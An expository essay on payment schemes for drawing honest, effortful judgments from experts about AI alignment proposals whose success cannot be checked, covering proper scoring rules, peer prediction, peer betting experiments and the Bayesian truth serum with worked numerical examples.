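# Rewarding honest expert judgment on AI alignment when the answers cannot be checked

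## Why questions without answers defeat ordinary scoring

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Researchers propose ways to do this, such as a training method or a protocol in which one model checks another, and funders, laboratories and governments ask experts to judge the proposals. The hardest question is usually whether a proposal would work on a system more capable than its designers. An expert can answer that the probability is 20%. But nobody will learn the right answer in time to compare it with hers, so whoever asked has no obvious way to tell whether she believes that number, whether she spent an afternoon or a month on it, or whether she is any good at such judgments.

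A question like this is unresolvable, meaning nobody will observe its answer in time to score the people who answered it. Economists and computer scientists have worked on the general problem for about two decades under the name "information elicitation without verification". Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment schemes for it and calls the evidence on whether they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak". These schemes are substitutes for ordinary scoring, which works well when answers do arrive.

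### Scoring when the answer arrives

That tool is the proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by stating her true probability. It comes from meteorology. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a formula that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Write $p$ for the probability she states, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two best-known rules are

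$$\text{quadratic: } (p-y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{logarithmic: } -\log(\text{probability she gave to what happened})$$

Both are penalties, so lower is better. To turn one into a payment, subtract it from a fixed sum.

Suppose a laboratory asks an expert how likely a monitoring tool is to catch nine in ten planted attacks in next month's test. It pays her 100 dollars minus 100 times the quadratic penalty, which is the squared difference between her stated probability and the outcome (1 if the tool succeeds, 0 if it fails). She privately believes 70%. If she says 70%, her penalty is 0.09 with probability 0.7 and 0.49 with probability 0.3, which averages 0.21, so she expects 79 dollars. If she says 90% to look decisive, or 50% to sound safe, the average penalty rises to 0.25 and she expects 75 dollars. In general, if she believes $q$ and says $p$, her expected penalty is $q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$. Only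 the last term depends on what she says, and it is zero only when $p = q$. Honesty also minimizes the expected penalty under the logarithmic rule (0.61 for saying 70% against 0.76 for saying 90%, in natural logarithms), and that rule's penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty.

Some sensible-looking formulas reward exaggeration. If the laboratory penalized her by the absolute difference between $p$ and $y$, her average penalty would be 0.42 for reporting honestly and 0.30 for claiming 100%.

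As Lehmann notes, the guarantee covers people who care only about expected money, and someone who dislikes risk may give an answer that differs from what she believes. The guarantee still holds when it is uncertain whether the answer will ever turn up. If the laboratory has a 5% chance of running the test, every expected payment shrinks by the same factor and honesty still pays best, though its advantage over exaggeration falls from 4 dollars to 20 cents. The rule fails if the chance is zero or depends on the answer itself.

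### How the answer goes missing

Some answers can never be checked directly. When a model gives a false reply, for example, researchers can gather indirect evidence about whether it internally represented the true answer, but no later event settles the question. Lehmann compares this to a drug trial in which only the participants know what side effects they felt.

Other answers depend on what would have happened if someone had made a different decision. A laboratory might reject a training method that an expert said would produce a safer model than the one it chose. She may be right, but that model is never trained, so her claim can't be checked. Lehmann points out that policy-makers face the same problem whenever an expert predicts the effects of a decision they then don't make.

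Some questions will be answered, but too late for the decision that depends on them. Forecasts of existential risk over a century are the obvious case, but even a few years can be too long. If a funder must choose this quarter which oversight methods to back, and the systems those methods are for arrive in three years, the funder can't use the results to decide whose advice to take now. A promise to pay the advisers in three years based on those results could still keep them honest, if they believed it.

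Scoring also fails when the event being predicted would leave nobody alive to be paid. Suppose the question is whether a certain system, once deployed, will kill everyone. An expert who privately puts the risk at 60% expects to be paid only in the 40% of cases where people survive. Under the quadratic scheme above, she expects 25.60 dollars for reporting 60% and 40 dollars for reporting zero. Her best report is zero whatever she believes. Lehmann makes the same argument about an employee asked whether the firm will go bankrupt. In theory, paying the expert now and taking some of the money back if the world survives would solve the problem, provided that she can spend it first and that someone can collect from her later.

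In the remaining case, the answer can be found, but finding it is dangerous. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to a patient is very informative but may kill the patient. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not track what the doctor cares about. Much AI work has tolerable options between those extremes. A developer who wants a model that makes money can score it on a virtual trading wallet, then on a real one, then on the value of a company it runs, with the risk rising gradually. Griffin isn't claiming that building such a model is safe, only that measuring its success is. For alignment, the direct test would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the resulting catastrophe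 and then adjust the weights.

So researchers measure other things. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists honesty evaluations, experiments on "model organisms" (models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw) and probes of a model's internal activity. The paper's larger concern is that automated alignment research will contain errors nobody detects. Each of these methods produces a number, but deciding how far that number applies to a much more capable system requires the same judgment the funder wanted to buy.

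Some alignment work can still be scored. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates empirical alignment work from conceptual work. Empirical work looks to him like normal science, and people should be able to evaluate it about as well, whereas for conceptual work they must fall back on "just thinking about it". A proper scoring rule can, for example, reward forecasts of whether an experiment will replicate. Even when the answer itself can't be observed, related data often can. *Elicitability* (2025), an economics paper, examines what a client can get an analyst to reveal when the client will later see some data but not the quantity of interest. It shows that this varies widely with the amount of data and with the statistical model that connects the data to that quantity. In one of its cases, payments can draw out only the analyst's probability that a trial will come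 out positive. Similarly, a laboratory that will only ever see a test on a small model can reward beliefs about that test, but it can reward beliefs about the large model only to the extent that the test is tied to the large model.

People disagree about how closely they are tied. Griffin traces this to two further disagreements, over how much today's empirical work has taught anyone about superhuman systems and how smoothly capabilities will grow. If each generation of models differs only slightly from the last, people can resolve the opening question gradually by trying the proposal on systems ever closer to the one they worry about. That would leave far fewer unresolvable questions, but probably still some, since at some point the proposal has to carry over from systems whose behaviour people can check to systems whose behaviour they can't.

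### Honesty, effort and knowing whom to trust

When the answer to a question eventually becomes known, a proper scoring rule has three separate effects. It gets people to say what they believe, it gets them to work at forming a belief, and over enough questions it shows whose beliefs are accurate.

Scoring also rewards effort. An expert who knows nothing about the monitoring tool can honestly report 50% and expect 75 dollars. If a study would leave her at either 90% or 10%, she would then expect 91 dollars. The study is therefore worth 16 dollars to her, and she'll do it if it costs her less than that. Under a flat fee, it is worth nothing to her. As Lehmann observes, a purely self-interested expert on a flat fee has no reason to spend any money or effort, however little, on finding out. She might still be honest, in the sense of accurately reporting an unresearched first impression.

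Ranking people is harder than it sounds, even when the answers are known. The usual method is to average each forecaster's penalties and prefer the lower average, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Without answers, ranking becomes a separate problem from the other two. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) say a scheme has "measurement integrity" if its payments measure the quality of each person's reports. A scheme can have sound incentives without this property. In their grading example, an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B, even if the average is respectable. In simulations and on real peer-grading data, they found that the schemes that measured quality best were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting, although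 adding a statistical model of the graders sometimes improved both measurement and resistance to it.

The purpose of scoring depends on who is paying for the judgments. A foundation that already trusts its five reviewers mostly needs them to be candid and work hard. If it is choosing reviewers from two hundred applicants, it needs to rank them, and a scheme that only makes honesty profitable won't do that.

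All of these jobs also assume someone who already wants the money. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts incentive theory, which arranges the situation around an agent with a "given and fixed utility function", with AI training, which changes what the system is disposed to pursue. A formula that is proper for a human forecaster therefore doesn't guarantee that a model trained on it will be honest elsewhere.

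### Why colleagues' reports can't simply replace the answer

When there is no known answer to check a judgment against, the natural substitute is another expert's opinion. We need three ideas from game theory to see how well this can work. Suppose Ana and Ben each review an alignment proposal. Before reading it, both think that 30% of such proposals are sound. The assumption that all experts start from the same probabilities is called the common prior. Each then forms a private impression, favourable or unfavourable, which is called the expert's signal. Suppose sound proposals make a favourable impression 80% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time. A favourable impression then raises Ana's probability that the proposal is sound from 30% to 53%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 11%. An equilibrium is a pair of reporting habits, one for each expert, where neither gains by changing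 alone. If honesty is each expert's best choice when the other is honest, then honest reporting by both is a truthful equilibrium.

The model in which experts share a prior and each receive a single signal is too simple for alignment research. Alignment researchers notoriously start from different probabilities, and one who spends a month studying a proposal forms more than one impression of it. Lehmann reports that public forecasting datasets often show very different priors, and argues that the model suits data labelling and self-report surveys but fails in more complex settings.

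Even in this simplified setting, if a payment depends only on what Ana and Ben write, it can't make honesty best for Ana whatever Ben does and also give her a reason to read the proposal. Suppose Ben writes "sound" regardless of what he thinks. Ana's payment then depends only on her own word. If one word pays more, she should write it whatever her impression of the proposal, so honesty is best after both favourable and unfavourable impressions only if the two words pay the same. The same is true if Ben always writes "unsound". For honesty to be best in both cases, the payment can't depend on what Ana writes, which leaves her no reason to read the proposal. Adding more reviewers changes nothing, since the argument works with all of their reports held fixed.

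Scoring Ana against a real outcome avoids this problem because her impression carries information about the outcome whether or not her colleagues pay attention. If she is scored against a colleague's report instead, that link breaks when the colleague stops paying attention. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) write in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that when the others ignore their private information, "agents can only be rewarded for coordination, not for accuracy". Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, note that an expert can also gain by misreporting when some of her peers are untruthful. For example, if the payment rewards agreement and Ben always writes the opposite of what he thinks, Ana may do best to write the opposite of what she thinks too.

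The problem can be partly solved when experts answer many similar questions. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, designed a payment under which honesty is never worse than any alternative, whatever the others do. It needs only four questions if they are yes-or-no, and Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, proved that no payment of this type works with a smaller fixed number. The argument above doesn't apply because the design adds restrictions. The questions must look alike in advance and be independent of one another, and each expert must treat them all the same way. Honesty can also tie with other strategies. If everyone else's reports are uninformative, Ana expects zero whatever she does, and if she swaps "sound" and "unsound" throughout, she expects exactly what honesty would have earned.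 Kong also grants that no such scheme can motivate effort when nobody else is making any. Liu and Chen get a stronger guarantee, but they need many questions, many experts, and one piece of outside information about how common the true answers are. Questions about four alignment proposals are not independent if the proposals all rest on the same doubtful assumption about superhuman systems, so it's unclear how often an alignment panel could use either scheme as designed.

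With a single question, designers settle for the weaker promise of a truthful equilibrium, and even that requires them to know what the experts believe or to ask for more than their answer. Radanovic and Faltings (2017) start from this requirement in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* and show that, when designers can do neither, the number of dishonest reports has to grow with the logarithm of the number of experts. Growth that slow hardly matters among thousands of raters, but it may matter on a panel of eight alignment researchers.

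## Peer prediction: scoring one expert's report against another's

The simplest way to use a second expert is to pay both experts when their answers match. Lehmann traces this scheme, known as output agreement, to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish. Two players saw the same picture and earned points when they typed the same label, which produced a cheap supply of labelled images. Matching works when the obvious answer is also the right one. But in Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx and doubts that her partner will is better off typing just "lynx".

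Reviewers of research proposals face the same temptation. Suppose 1 alignment proposal in 10 is sound, and a reviewer finds a sound proposal promising 80% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. Ana reads a proposal and finds it promising. That raises her probability that it is sound from 10% to only 23%, because unsound proposals are so much more common. The chance that Ben also finds it promising is

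$$0.229 \times 0.80 + 0.771 \times 0.30 \approx 0.41$$

If a funder pays 100 dollars for a match, Ana expects 41 dollars for truthfully writing "promising" and 59 dollars for writing "unpromising". If she had found the proposal unpromising, Ben would have agreed 68% of the time, so "unpromising" would still have been her best answer. Ben reasons the same way, so they both reject every proposal and the funder learns nothing from their reports.

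The failure depends on the share of proposals that are sound. If that share were 30%, Ana would expect Ben to agree with her 57% of the time when her impression was favourable and 65% of the time when it was unfavourable, so paying for matching reports would reward honesty. For reviewers this accurate, matching rewards honesty only when between 20% and 70% of proposals are sound. Outside that range, one of the two impressions is so unusual that an expert who has it should expect her colleague to disagree.

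One fix still rewards experts for matching reports but pays more when the shared answer is rare. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) proposes dividing the reward for a match by the square root of a measure of the answer's popularity. The funder needs many comparable items to estimate popularity, so the rule suits restaurant reviews better than a single question about superhuman systems.

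### Scoring the forecast behind the report

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed the peer-prediction method, a fix that needs only one question. Ana's impression is weak evidence about Ben's. There is a 41% chance that he finds the proposal promising if she does, and a 32% chance if she doesn't. The funder can calculate both numbers in advance and use them as follows.

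1. Ana and Ben each report "promising" or "unpromising" without seeing the other's report.
2. The funder converts Ana's word into a forecast that Ben will report "promising": 41% if she wrote "promising", 32% if she wrote "unpromising".
3. The funder scores that forecast against what Ben actually reported, using a proper scoring rule.
4. The funder does the same for Ben, with Ana's report as the outcome.

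Under a payment of 100 dollars minus 100 times the quadratic penalty, Ana faces these amounts:

| Ana's report | Forecast that Ben reports "promising" | Pay if he does | Pay if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Promising" | 41% | $65.69 | $82.84 |
| "Unpromising" | 32% | $53.13 | $90.05 |

If she finds the proposal promising, she expects $75.73 for saying so and $74.76 for lying. If she finds it unpromising, she expects $78.41 for saying so and $77.43 for lying. The funder does the arithmetic, so she only has to report her impression.

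The proof that honesty is an equilibrium takes a few lines. Let $g(s)$ be the probability that Ben's impression is favourable when Ana's impression is $s$, and suppose that Ben reports honestly. If Ana reports $a$, the funder scores her on the forecast $g(a)$. Her expected quadratic penalty is then

$$g(s)\,\bigl(1-g(s)\bigr) + \bigl(g(a)-g(s)\bigr)^2$$

Ana's report affects only the last term. That term is zero if she reports $a=s$ and positive if she reports the other impression, provided the two impressions lead to different forecasts. So honesty is strictly best for Ana when Ben is honest. The same argument holds for Ben, so honest reporting by both is an equilibrium. Miller and colleagues prove this result for any strictly proper rule and any finite number of possible impressions.

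The proof needs only that proviso, which Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. It means that different signals must imply different forecasts of the peer's report. They show that it fails only by coincidence, but they assume that good and bad products make different impressions on raters. If alignment reviewers found unsound proposals promising as often as sound ones, the funder would make the same forecast of Ben's report whatever Ana's impression was, and no payment based on that forecast could reward honesty. This is unlikely with restaurants but a real possibility with proposals about systems nobody has built.

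### How little honesty earns

Even when the condition holds, the reward for honesty can be tiny. By the formula above, a lie lowers Ana's expected score by the squared gap between the two forecasts, which is $(0.414-0.315)^2$, or about 0.01 on a quadratic scale from 0 to 1. In the table, that is 98 cents out of a payment of about 75 dollars.

The incentive is weak partly because Ana is scored against Ben's report instead of the truth. If the funder could observe whether the proposal was sound and scored Ana on that, reporting a disappointed reviewer's 3% when she believed 23% would cost her 3.91 dollars, four times as much. Ben's chance of a favourable impression differs by only 50 percentage points between sound and unsound proposals, so a shift in Ana's belief about soundness shifts her forecast of Ben by half as much. The loss from misreporting depends on the square of that shift, so it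 falls to a quarter. The incentive is weakest on the questions that experts find hardest to judge. If reviewers found sound proposals promising 50% of the time instead of 80%, honesty would earn Ana less than 3 cents.

The reward for effort is even smaller. Ana's expected payment is $77.13 if she writes "unpromising" without reading the proposal and $77.47 if she reads it and reports honestly, a difference of 34 cents.

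Miller and colleagues solve this in principle by multiplying every payment by the same number. Honesty remains optimal and effort earns more, so a large enough multiplier will cover any fixed cost of reading. The funder can then subtract a constant to keep the average payment reasonable. With at least three raters, he can even have them fund one another's payments, so that the scheme costs him nothing overall. But if a careful reading takes 500 dollars' worth of Ana's time, the funder would have to multiply the payments in the table by about 1,460. The gap between her best and worst payments would then be some 54,000 dollars, and which one she received would depend largely on a colleague's opinion.

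Most reviewers would refuse that gamble, but the theory assumes they don't mind risk. Miller and colleagues suggest paying reviewers in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, so that a better score gives a better chance of winning. They also suggest scoring each reviewer against several peers and averaging the results, which removes the luck of being paired with an eccentric but leaves the risk of not knowing whether the proposal is sound.

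### What the funder has to know

So far the funder has known the base rate and both reviewers' habits, and the reviewers have agreed with him. Reading the table as a bet shows how much depends on these assumptions. Writing "promising" instead of "unpromising" gains Ana $12.56 if Ben also writes "promising" and loses her $7.22 if he doesn't. She breaks even if she thinks there is a 36.5% chance that he will, which is halfway between the two forecasts. Honesty is best for her only if a favourable impression leaves her estimate above 36.5% and an unfavourable one leaves it below.

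Now suppose the funder assumes that 10% of proposals are sound and Ana disagrees. If she thinks the true share is below about 5%, even a proposal she likes leaves her under 36.5%, and she should write "unpromising" every time. If she thinks it is above about 34%, she should write "promising" every time. In both cases the funder learns something about her initial estimate but nothing about the proposal. Alignment researchers' initial estimates easily differ by that much. Lehmann doubts that, in most real applications, a funder would know the prior or how reviewers update on what they see.

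Miller and colleagues describe how a website can estimate the prior from old ratings, by counting how many past products drew favourable reports from 10% of raters, how many from 20%, and so on. This needs no record of which products were truly good, which makes it more usable for alignment than it first sounds. But it does need many honest reviews of each past item, and old items that resemble the new ones. Their example of a hard case is a new National Science Foundation programme on a topic that has attracted few proposals, where the programme officer and the reviewers may all expect different things. In that case, they would let reviewers state their priors too, ideally before reading the proposal.

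A reviewer may also know something about her peer that the funder doesn't. Miller and colleagues imagine an economist on a mixed panel who can guess how the computer scientists will see a proposal. If the funder asks only for her own view, she may shade it so that the forecast he bases on it, of the next reviewer's rating, comes closer to her own forecast. In the extreme case she becomes a yes-man and reports what she thinks the boss will think. Their remedy is to ask for each kind of judgment separately, so that the economist rates the proposal once as an economist would and once as a computer scientist would. On an alignment panel, that might mean asking a reviewer both whether she finds the proposal convincing and whether an interpretability researcher would.

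Other designs need less knowledge of the prior but rely on comparisons between items. In *Carrot and Stick* (2024), each person judges only which of two items is better. Honesty is a strict equilibrium if, roughly, whenever people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as strongly. In *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, Baillon and Xu offer people bets on how an item's rating will compare with that of a randomly chosen item, and they don't need to assume that people share a prior, resemble one another or are indifferent to risk. A funder might use either design to rank forty proposals, but neither works for a single question about a single proposal.

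### Letting a third expert make the forecast

The funder can also have an expert do the forecasting that the funder doesn't know enough to do. In *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) divide the work among three people. The target gives an opinion, the expert forecasts that opinion, and the source gives an opinion that helps the expert improve the forecast.

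Suppose Ana has read the proposal and finds it promising, and Ben and Chloe have each reported whether they do. The funder tosses a coin to assign their roles, and Ben becomes the target and Chloe the source. Ana first uses her own impression alone to forecast a 41% chance that Ben reported "promising". The funder then shows her Chloe's report. Ana raises her forecast to 52% if Chloe wrote "promising" and lowers it to 34% if she wrote "unpromising".

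The payments use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to Ben's actual report. Ana's score is $L_1$ for the first forecast and $L_2$ for the revised one.

$$\text{expert: } L_1 + L_2 \qquad \text{source: } L_2 - 3L_1 \qquad \text{target: } 0$$

Ana should state her true probabilities, because the logarithmic rule is proper. Chloe can affect only $L_2$, since Ana made her first forecast before seeing Chloe's report. If Chloe lies, Ana revises in the wrong direction and Chloe's expected pay falls. Ben earns nothing as the target. But he reported before the coin toss, when he had an even chance of being the source, so honesty was best for him too.

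Because of the factor of three, the three payments add up to $2(L_2 - L_1)$, twice the improvement in Ana's forecast. On average, that improvement measures how much Chloe's report reveals about Ben's beyond what Ana already knew, and distorting either report cannot increase it. Honest reporting therefore earns the group more than any other equilibrium, apart from those in which people consistently swap the labels. The 2005 method doesn't guarantee that honest reporting earns more than an uninformative equilibrium.

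Schoenebeck and Yu also give a version that pays the target $L_2 - L_1$, so that Ben earns more when Chloe's report makes his answer look more likely. This version relies on a special property of the logarithmic score, under which Chloe's report is exactly as informative about Ben's as Ben's is about Chloe's. With the quadratic rule, misreporting can earn more than honesty. In their counterexample, a target expects to earn 0.088 by reporting honestly and 0.099 by reporting one of his three possible impressions as another.

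With these designs, the funder needs no prior, and the reviewers can differ systematically in what they value. Ana can also use context that a formula would miss. Schoenebeck and Yu describe a reviewer who likes a paper on an unpopular topic and concludes that a formula fitted to papers on all topics will mispredict her rating. A human forecaster would know that the topic was unpopular and could allow for it. But the three reviewers must still share a prior, and each must know how the others' impressions relate to her own. The relevance condition is also stricter, because Chloe's report must change Ana's forecast even after Ana has formed her own impression. If all three have absorbed the same arguments from the same few posts about a proposal, Chloe may have almost nothing to add, which shrinks her reward for honesty.

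### Reviewers with other motives, and peers who don't try

All these proofs assume that reviewers care only about the payment. In alignment research, a reviewer may have friends on the team that wrote the proposal, or work for a rival laboratory. Ana gains 98 cents by reporting honestly, so a motive to lie worth more than that would outweigh the payment. Miller and colleagues note that a larger multiplier can overcome any conflict of interest up to a chosen size, but a motive worth 1,000 dollars would require a multiplier of more than a thousand. The multiplier also affects how much effort reviewers make, so a funder who sets it high enough to overcome favouritism may pay for more reading than he wants.

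Many people also dislike lying, and even a mild aversion to it will influence a reviewer far more than 98 cents. That makes small incentives less worrying, but it also means that peer prediction may deserve little of the credit when a panel is honest. The payment can even discourage honesty. Miller and colleagues warn that honest raters will sometimes lose money by chance and may conclude that honesty was a mistake, and few of them will check the mathematics.

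The proofs also assume that peers are honest. In the 1-in-10 example, if about one reviewer in eight writes "unpromising" without reading anything, honesty becomes unprofitable for everyone else. When Ana finds a proposal promising, the chance that her peer reports the same is 41% times the share of reviewers who do the work. If she thinks that share is below 88%, the chance falls below her break-even figure of 36.5%, and she too should write "unpromising". A funder could lower his forecasts to compensate if he knew how many reviewers were lazy, but reviewers don't disclose this.

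### Experiments with peer betting

Peer prediction is also hard to use in practice because few people can follow the payment rule. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, replaced the scoring rule with a bet that they could explain in full. The organiser announces the share of "yes" answers that everyone expects beforehand. A person who answers "yes" earns a stake multiplied by the actual share minus the expected share, and a person who answers "no" earns the negative of that amount. If everyone gives the same answer, the organiser cancels all bets.

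In Ana's field, everyone expects 35% of reports to be "promising". If she finds the proposal promising, she raises her estimate to 41%, so with a stake of 100 dollars she expects to gain 6.43 dollars by reporting "promising". If she finds it unpromising, she expects to gain 3.46 dollars by reporting that. An uninformed guess earns nothing on average, so reading the proposal is worth 4.50 dollars. That is far more than 34 cents, mainly because the bet puts more money at risk. The experts also have to agree on less than in the 2005 method. They must all expect 35%, but they can disagree about how likely each possible share is.

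Baillon and colleagues tested whether such bets make people work. In May 2020 they gave 210 American students ten puzzles. Each puzzle showed two boxes of coloured balls. A coin toss had determined which box was the real one, and students had to pick it. In one puzzle, the boxes together held 120 yellow and 80 blue balls, with more than 60 of the yellow ones in the left box. Before choosing, students could draw a ball from the real box, but only if they first counted the zeros in a grid of digits.

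One group received a flat 3.25 pounds. Another also gained 20 pence for each correct pick and lost 20 pence for each wrong one. The third group bet on their peers. For example, a student who picked the left box gained 22 pence if 82% of the others also picked it, against an expected 60%. Compared with flat pay, peer betting raised the share of puzzles on which students did the counting by 14 to 16 percentage points, and rewards for accuracy raised it by 23 points. The estimate for peer betting is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 4 or 5 points to 25 or 27, depending on the analysis.

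The researchers made a correct pick worth about 20 pence on average under both schemes, so smaller prizes don't explain why peer betting did worse. Students' doubts about whether others would do the counting might explain it. In the researchers' model, peers who skip the work and guess in proportion to the expected share move the final share back towards that expectation, which reduces everyone else's reward for working. The students in the peer-betting group who skipped the counting did guess in roughly those proportions.

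The experiment is better evidence about effort than about honesty. Students had no reason to misreport a ball they had drawn, and those on flat pay mostly followed their draws too. So Baillon and colleagues ran a second study on something people might prefer to hide. In October and November 2020 they asked 692 students in the United Kingdom about eight situations that broke Covid-19 guidance, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. An initial survey of 50 of them provided the expected shares for the next week's bets, and the answers given under betting that week provided the expected shares for the week after.

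When the questions asked whether something had happened "at least once", students who bet were about 10 points more likely than those on flat pay to admit it in the first week of betting, and 8 to 9 points more likely in the second. Showing students the previous week's figures without a bet made no difference, which suggests that the money mattered. When the questions asked about "at least twice", betting had no effect. The researchers think a repeated breach is harder to admit because it is harder to blame on other people.

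Nobody knows how many students broke the guidance, so a higher share admitting it may not mean that more answered honestly. The expected shares for the first week's bets came from a survey that paid a flat fee. If people under-report when paid a flat fee, as the researchers suspected, a student who foresaw this could profit by answering "true" whatever she had done. The second week's results are better evidence because the expected shares came from answers given under betting.

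Lehmann cautions that students who bet in the Covid-19 study reported understanding the survey less well than the other students did. Lehmann also cautions that a closely related betting scheme for events that never resolve, developed in *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025), did not produce more truthful answers than simply asking.

Baillon and colleagues recruited students because the model requires people who are all equally likely to form each impression, and they advise using peer betting only within homogeneous groups. A panel drawn from rival schools of alignment research is far from homogeneous. The funder also needs an expected share that reviewers accept as their own estimate. He could post the last quarter's answers for a question he asks every quarter, as Baillon and colleagues did with the previous week's answers. But he has no earlier answers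 for a new kind of proposal, so he would have to ask the reviewers what they expect their colleagues to say.

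## The Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec, who teaches management and economics at MIT, proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also forecasts what share of the panel will give each possible answer. The organiser pays her more if her answer turns out to be more common than the panel predicted, and pays her separately for forecasting well.

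The funder can work out the prior from the reviewers' forecasts, whereas the 2005 peer-prediction method required him to know it already. In the 1-in-10 example, reviewers who find a proposal promising expect 41% of their colleagues to agree, and reviewers who don't expect 32% of their colleagues to find it promising. These forecasts are consistent only if an average of 35% of reviewers find a proposal promising, which is the prior.

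### Why people expect their own view to beat the forecast

Ana finds the proposal promising and expects 41% of the panel to agree. She knows that colleagues who dislike it will forecast only 32%, so the average forecast must fall between the two, and she expects the actual share of "promising" answers to be higher than that average. A reviewer who dislikes the proposal reasons the same way. She expects 68% of the panel to share her view, but knows that those who like the proposal expect only 59%. Each reviewer, even Ana, who expects to be in the minority, therefore thinks her own answer will be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the average forecast. Under a scheme that pays for agreement, Ana would have reported that she disliked the proposal.

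All this depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, cite a 1977 experiment in which Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be. Psychologists first called this "false consensus" and treated it as a mistake, but Dawes later argued that it is a reasonable inference from a sample of one. The pattern is common. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, found it in every group across three experiments on online workers. In one experiment, people who reported more heads from their own coin tosses predicted more heads from everybody else.

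### The formula

Let $\bar x_k$ be the share of the panel that gives answer $k$, and let $y_k$ be one expert's forecast of that share. Let $\bar y_k$ be the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts, which is what one gets by averaging their logarithms and converting back. An expert who gives answer $k$ scores

$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

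The information score is positive when her answer is more common than forecast. The prediction score is a version of the logarithmic scoring rule. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other, so she should forecast honestly. The organiser can set $\alpha$ to any positive number. If he sets it to 1, the scores across the panel add up to zero.

Suppose a large panel reads Ana's proposal. If the proposal is sound, 80% find it promising. They forecast 41.4% support and the other 20% forecast 31.5%, so the geometric mean of the forecasts is 39.2%. The information score for "promising" is $\ln(0.80/0.392)$, or 0.71. If the proposal is unsound, only 30% find it promising, the geometric mean is 34.2%, and the score is $\ln(0.30/0.342)$, or −0.13. The same steps give the scores for "unpromising".

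| Answer | Information score if sound | Information score if unsound |
|---|---|---|
| "Promising" | 0.713 | −0.132 |
| "Unpromising" | −1.106 | 0.069 |

Ana liked the proposal, so she thinks it is sound with probability 22.9%. Her expected information scores are

$$\text{"promising": } 0.229 \times 0.713 - 0.771 \times 0.132 \approx 0.06$$
$$\text{"unpromising": } -0.229 \times 1.106 + 0.771 \times 0.069 \approx -0.20$$

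If she had disliked it, she would expect 0.03 for saying so and −0.11 for lying. Her prediction score doesn't depend on which answer she gives.

At 100 dollars a point, honesty is worth 26 dollars to Ana when she likes the proposal and 14 dollars when she doesn't, compared with 98 cents under the 2005 method. Reading the proposal is worth about 9.50 dollars, compared with 34 cents under the 2005 method. Part of the difference arises because the truth serum puts several times as much money at risk. Another reason is that a large panel's verdict is a much better guide to soundness than Ben's opinion alone, since the panel splits 80 to 20 over a sound proposal and 30 to 70 over an unsound one.

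Ana will still usually lose money if she honestly endorses the proposal. There is a 77% chance that it is unsound and she loses $13 on her answer, and a 23% chance that it is sound and she gains $71.

The general reason honesty works is easier to see after a step of algebra. Write $\omega$ for the true state (sound or unsound), $a$ for the impression Ana reports and $k$ for the impression of some colleague. By Bayes' rule,

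$$\frac{P(a\mid \omega)}{P(a\mid k)} = \frac{P(\omega\mid a,k)}{P(\omega\mid k)}$$

The left side is the actual share of the panel with impression $a$, divided by the colleague's forecast of that share. Ana's information score is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over her colleagues. The right side is the factor by which the colleague's probability for the true state would rise if he learned that Ana's impression was $a$. So although nobody ever finds out whether the proposal is sound, the funder pays Ana as if she had told each colleague her impression, each had revised his probability that the proposal was sound, and someone had then scored the revisions against the truth. If she passes on a false impression, the revisions get worse on average.

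The algebra requires conditional independence, meaning reviewers' errors are unrelated once the true state is fixed. If the whole panel tends to fall for the same persuasive argument, the split reflects how persuasive the proposal is, and the funder pays for that information.

### A large panel with a common prior

The experts still have to share a prior. If the rest of the panel starts from 10%, then with the scores in the table, honesty is best for Ana only if her own starting estimate is between about 4% and 28%. The range under the 2005 method was about 5% to 34%, so the truth serum doesn't allow for more disagreement about the prior.

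Weaver and Prelec accept that it is unrealistic to assume that people share a prior. In theory, people who give the same answer should make the same forecast, but in practice their forecasts vary considerably. An organiser could use each expert's answer and forecast to check how far a panel is from sharing a prior, but Lehmann found no study that reported doing so. Lehmann also points out that if experts did share a prior, the organiser would need to ask only one of them for a forecast.

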